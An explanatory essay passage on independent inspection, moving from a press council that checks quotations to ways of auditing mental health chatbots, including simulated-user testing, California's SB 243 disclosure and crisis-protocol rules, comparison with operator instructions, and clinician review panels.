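The danger to press freedom is greater if a government runs the inspections. Officials who can demand a reporter's notes could target a hostile article and claim they picked it at random. A press council should therefore be independent of the government and choose its sample by a method that others can repeat. It should look at articles only after publication and judge whether the quotations are real, not whether the article is fair. Membership would have to be voluntary, and the worst newspapers might refuse to join. The council could still check their quotations against public sources, as anyone can.

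### Mental health chatbots

Two good therapists may disagree about the best reply to a distressed person who writes to a chatbot, so an inspector has nothing like a fare rule to check the chatbot's reply against.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests AI chatbots with simulated users, so nobody has to read a real patient's chats. The researchers created 30 user profiles, each with a particular vulnerability and intention, and had an AI model play each one in three separate conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Three conversations per profile can easily miss an occasional failure. A chatbot that responds dangerously to a given profile in 10% of conversations would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of completing all three without a dangerous response.

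Inspectors can check some of what a companion chatbot does without judging which reply was kindest. A California law, SB 243, requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and requires their operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An inspector can check whether the disclosure appeared, whether the chatbot followed the protocol, and whether the crisis line it recommended exists. An early version of the bill would also have required regular outside audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

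The operator's instructions to the chatbot can also serve as a reference record. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* takes this approach, comparing a chatbot's behaviour with what its makers told it to do. However, a chatbot that perfectly follows bad instructions will pass this check.

A panel of clinicians could read the remaining replies independently, and a reply would be marked only if none would defend it. The report would give the share of replies they all rejected and the share on which they disagreed, without forcing a verdict on every reply. This method would miss mediocre advice, and its results would depend on which clinicians were chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

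A chatbot could pass all of these checks and still leave people no better off. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to follow its users over time, ideally in a randomised trial that compared them with people who got some other kind of help.
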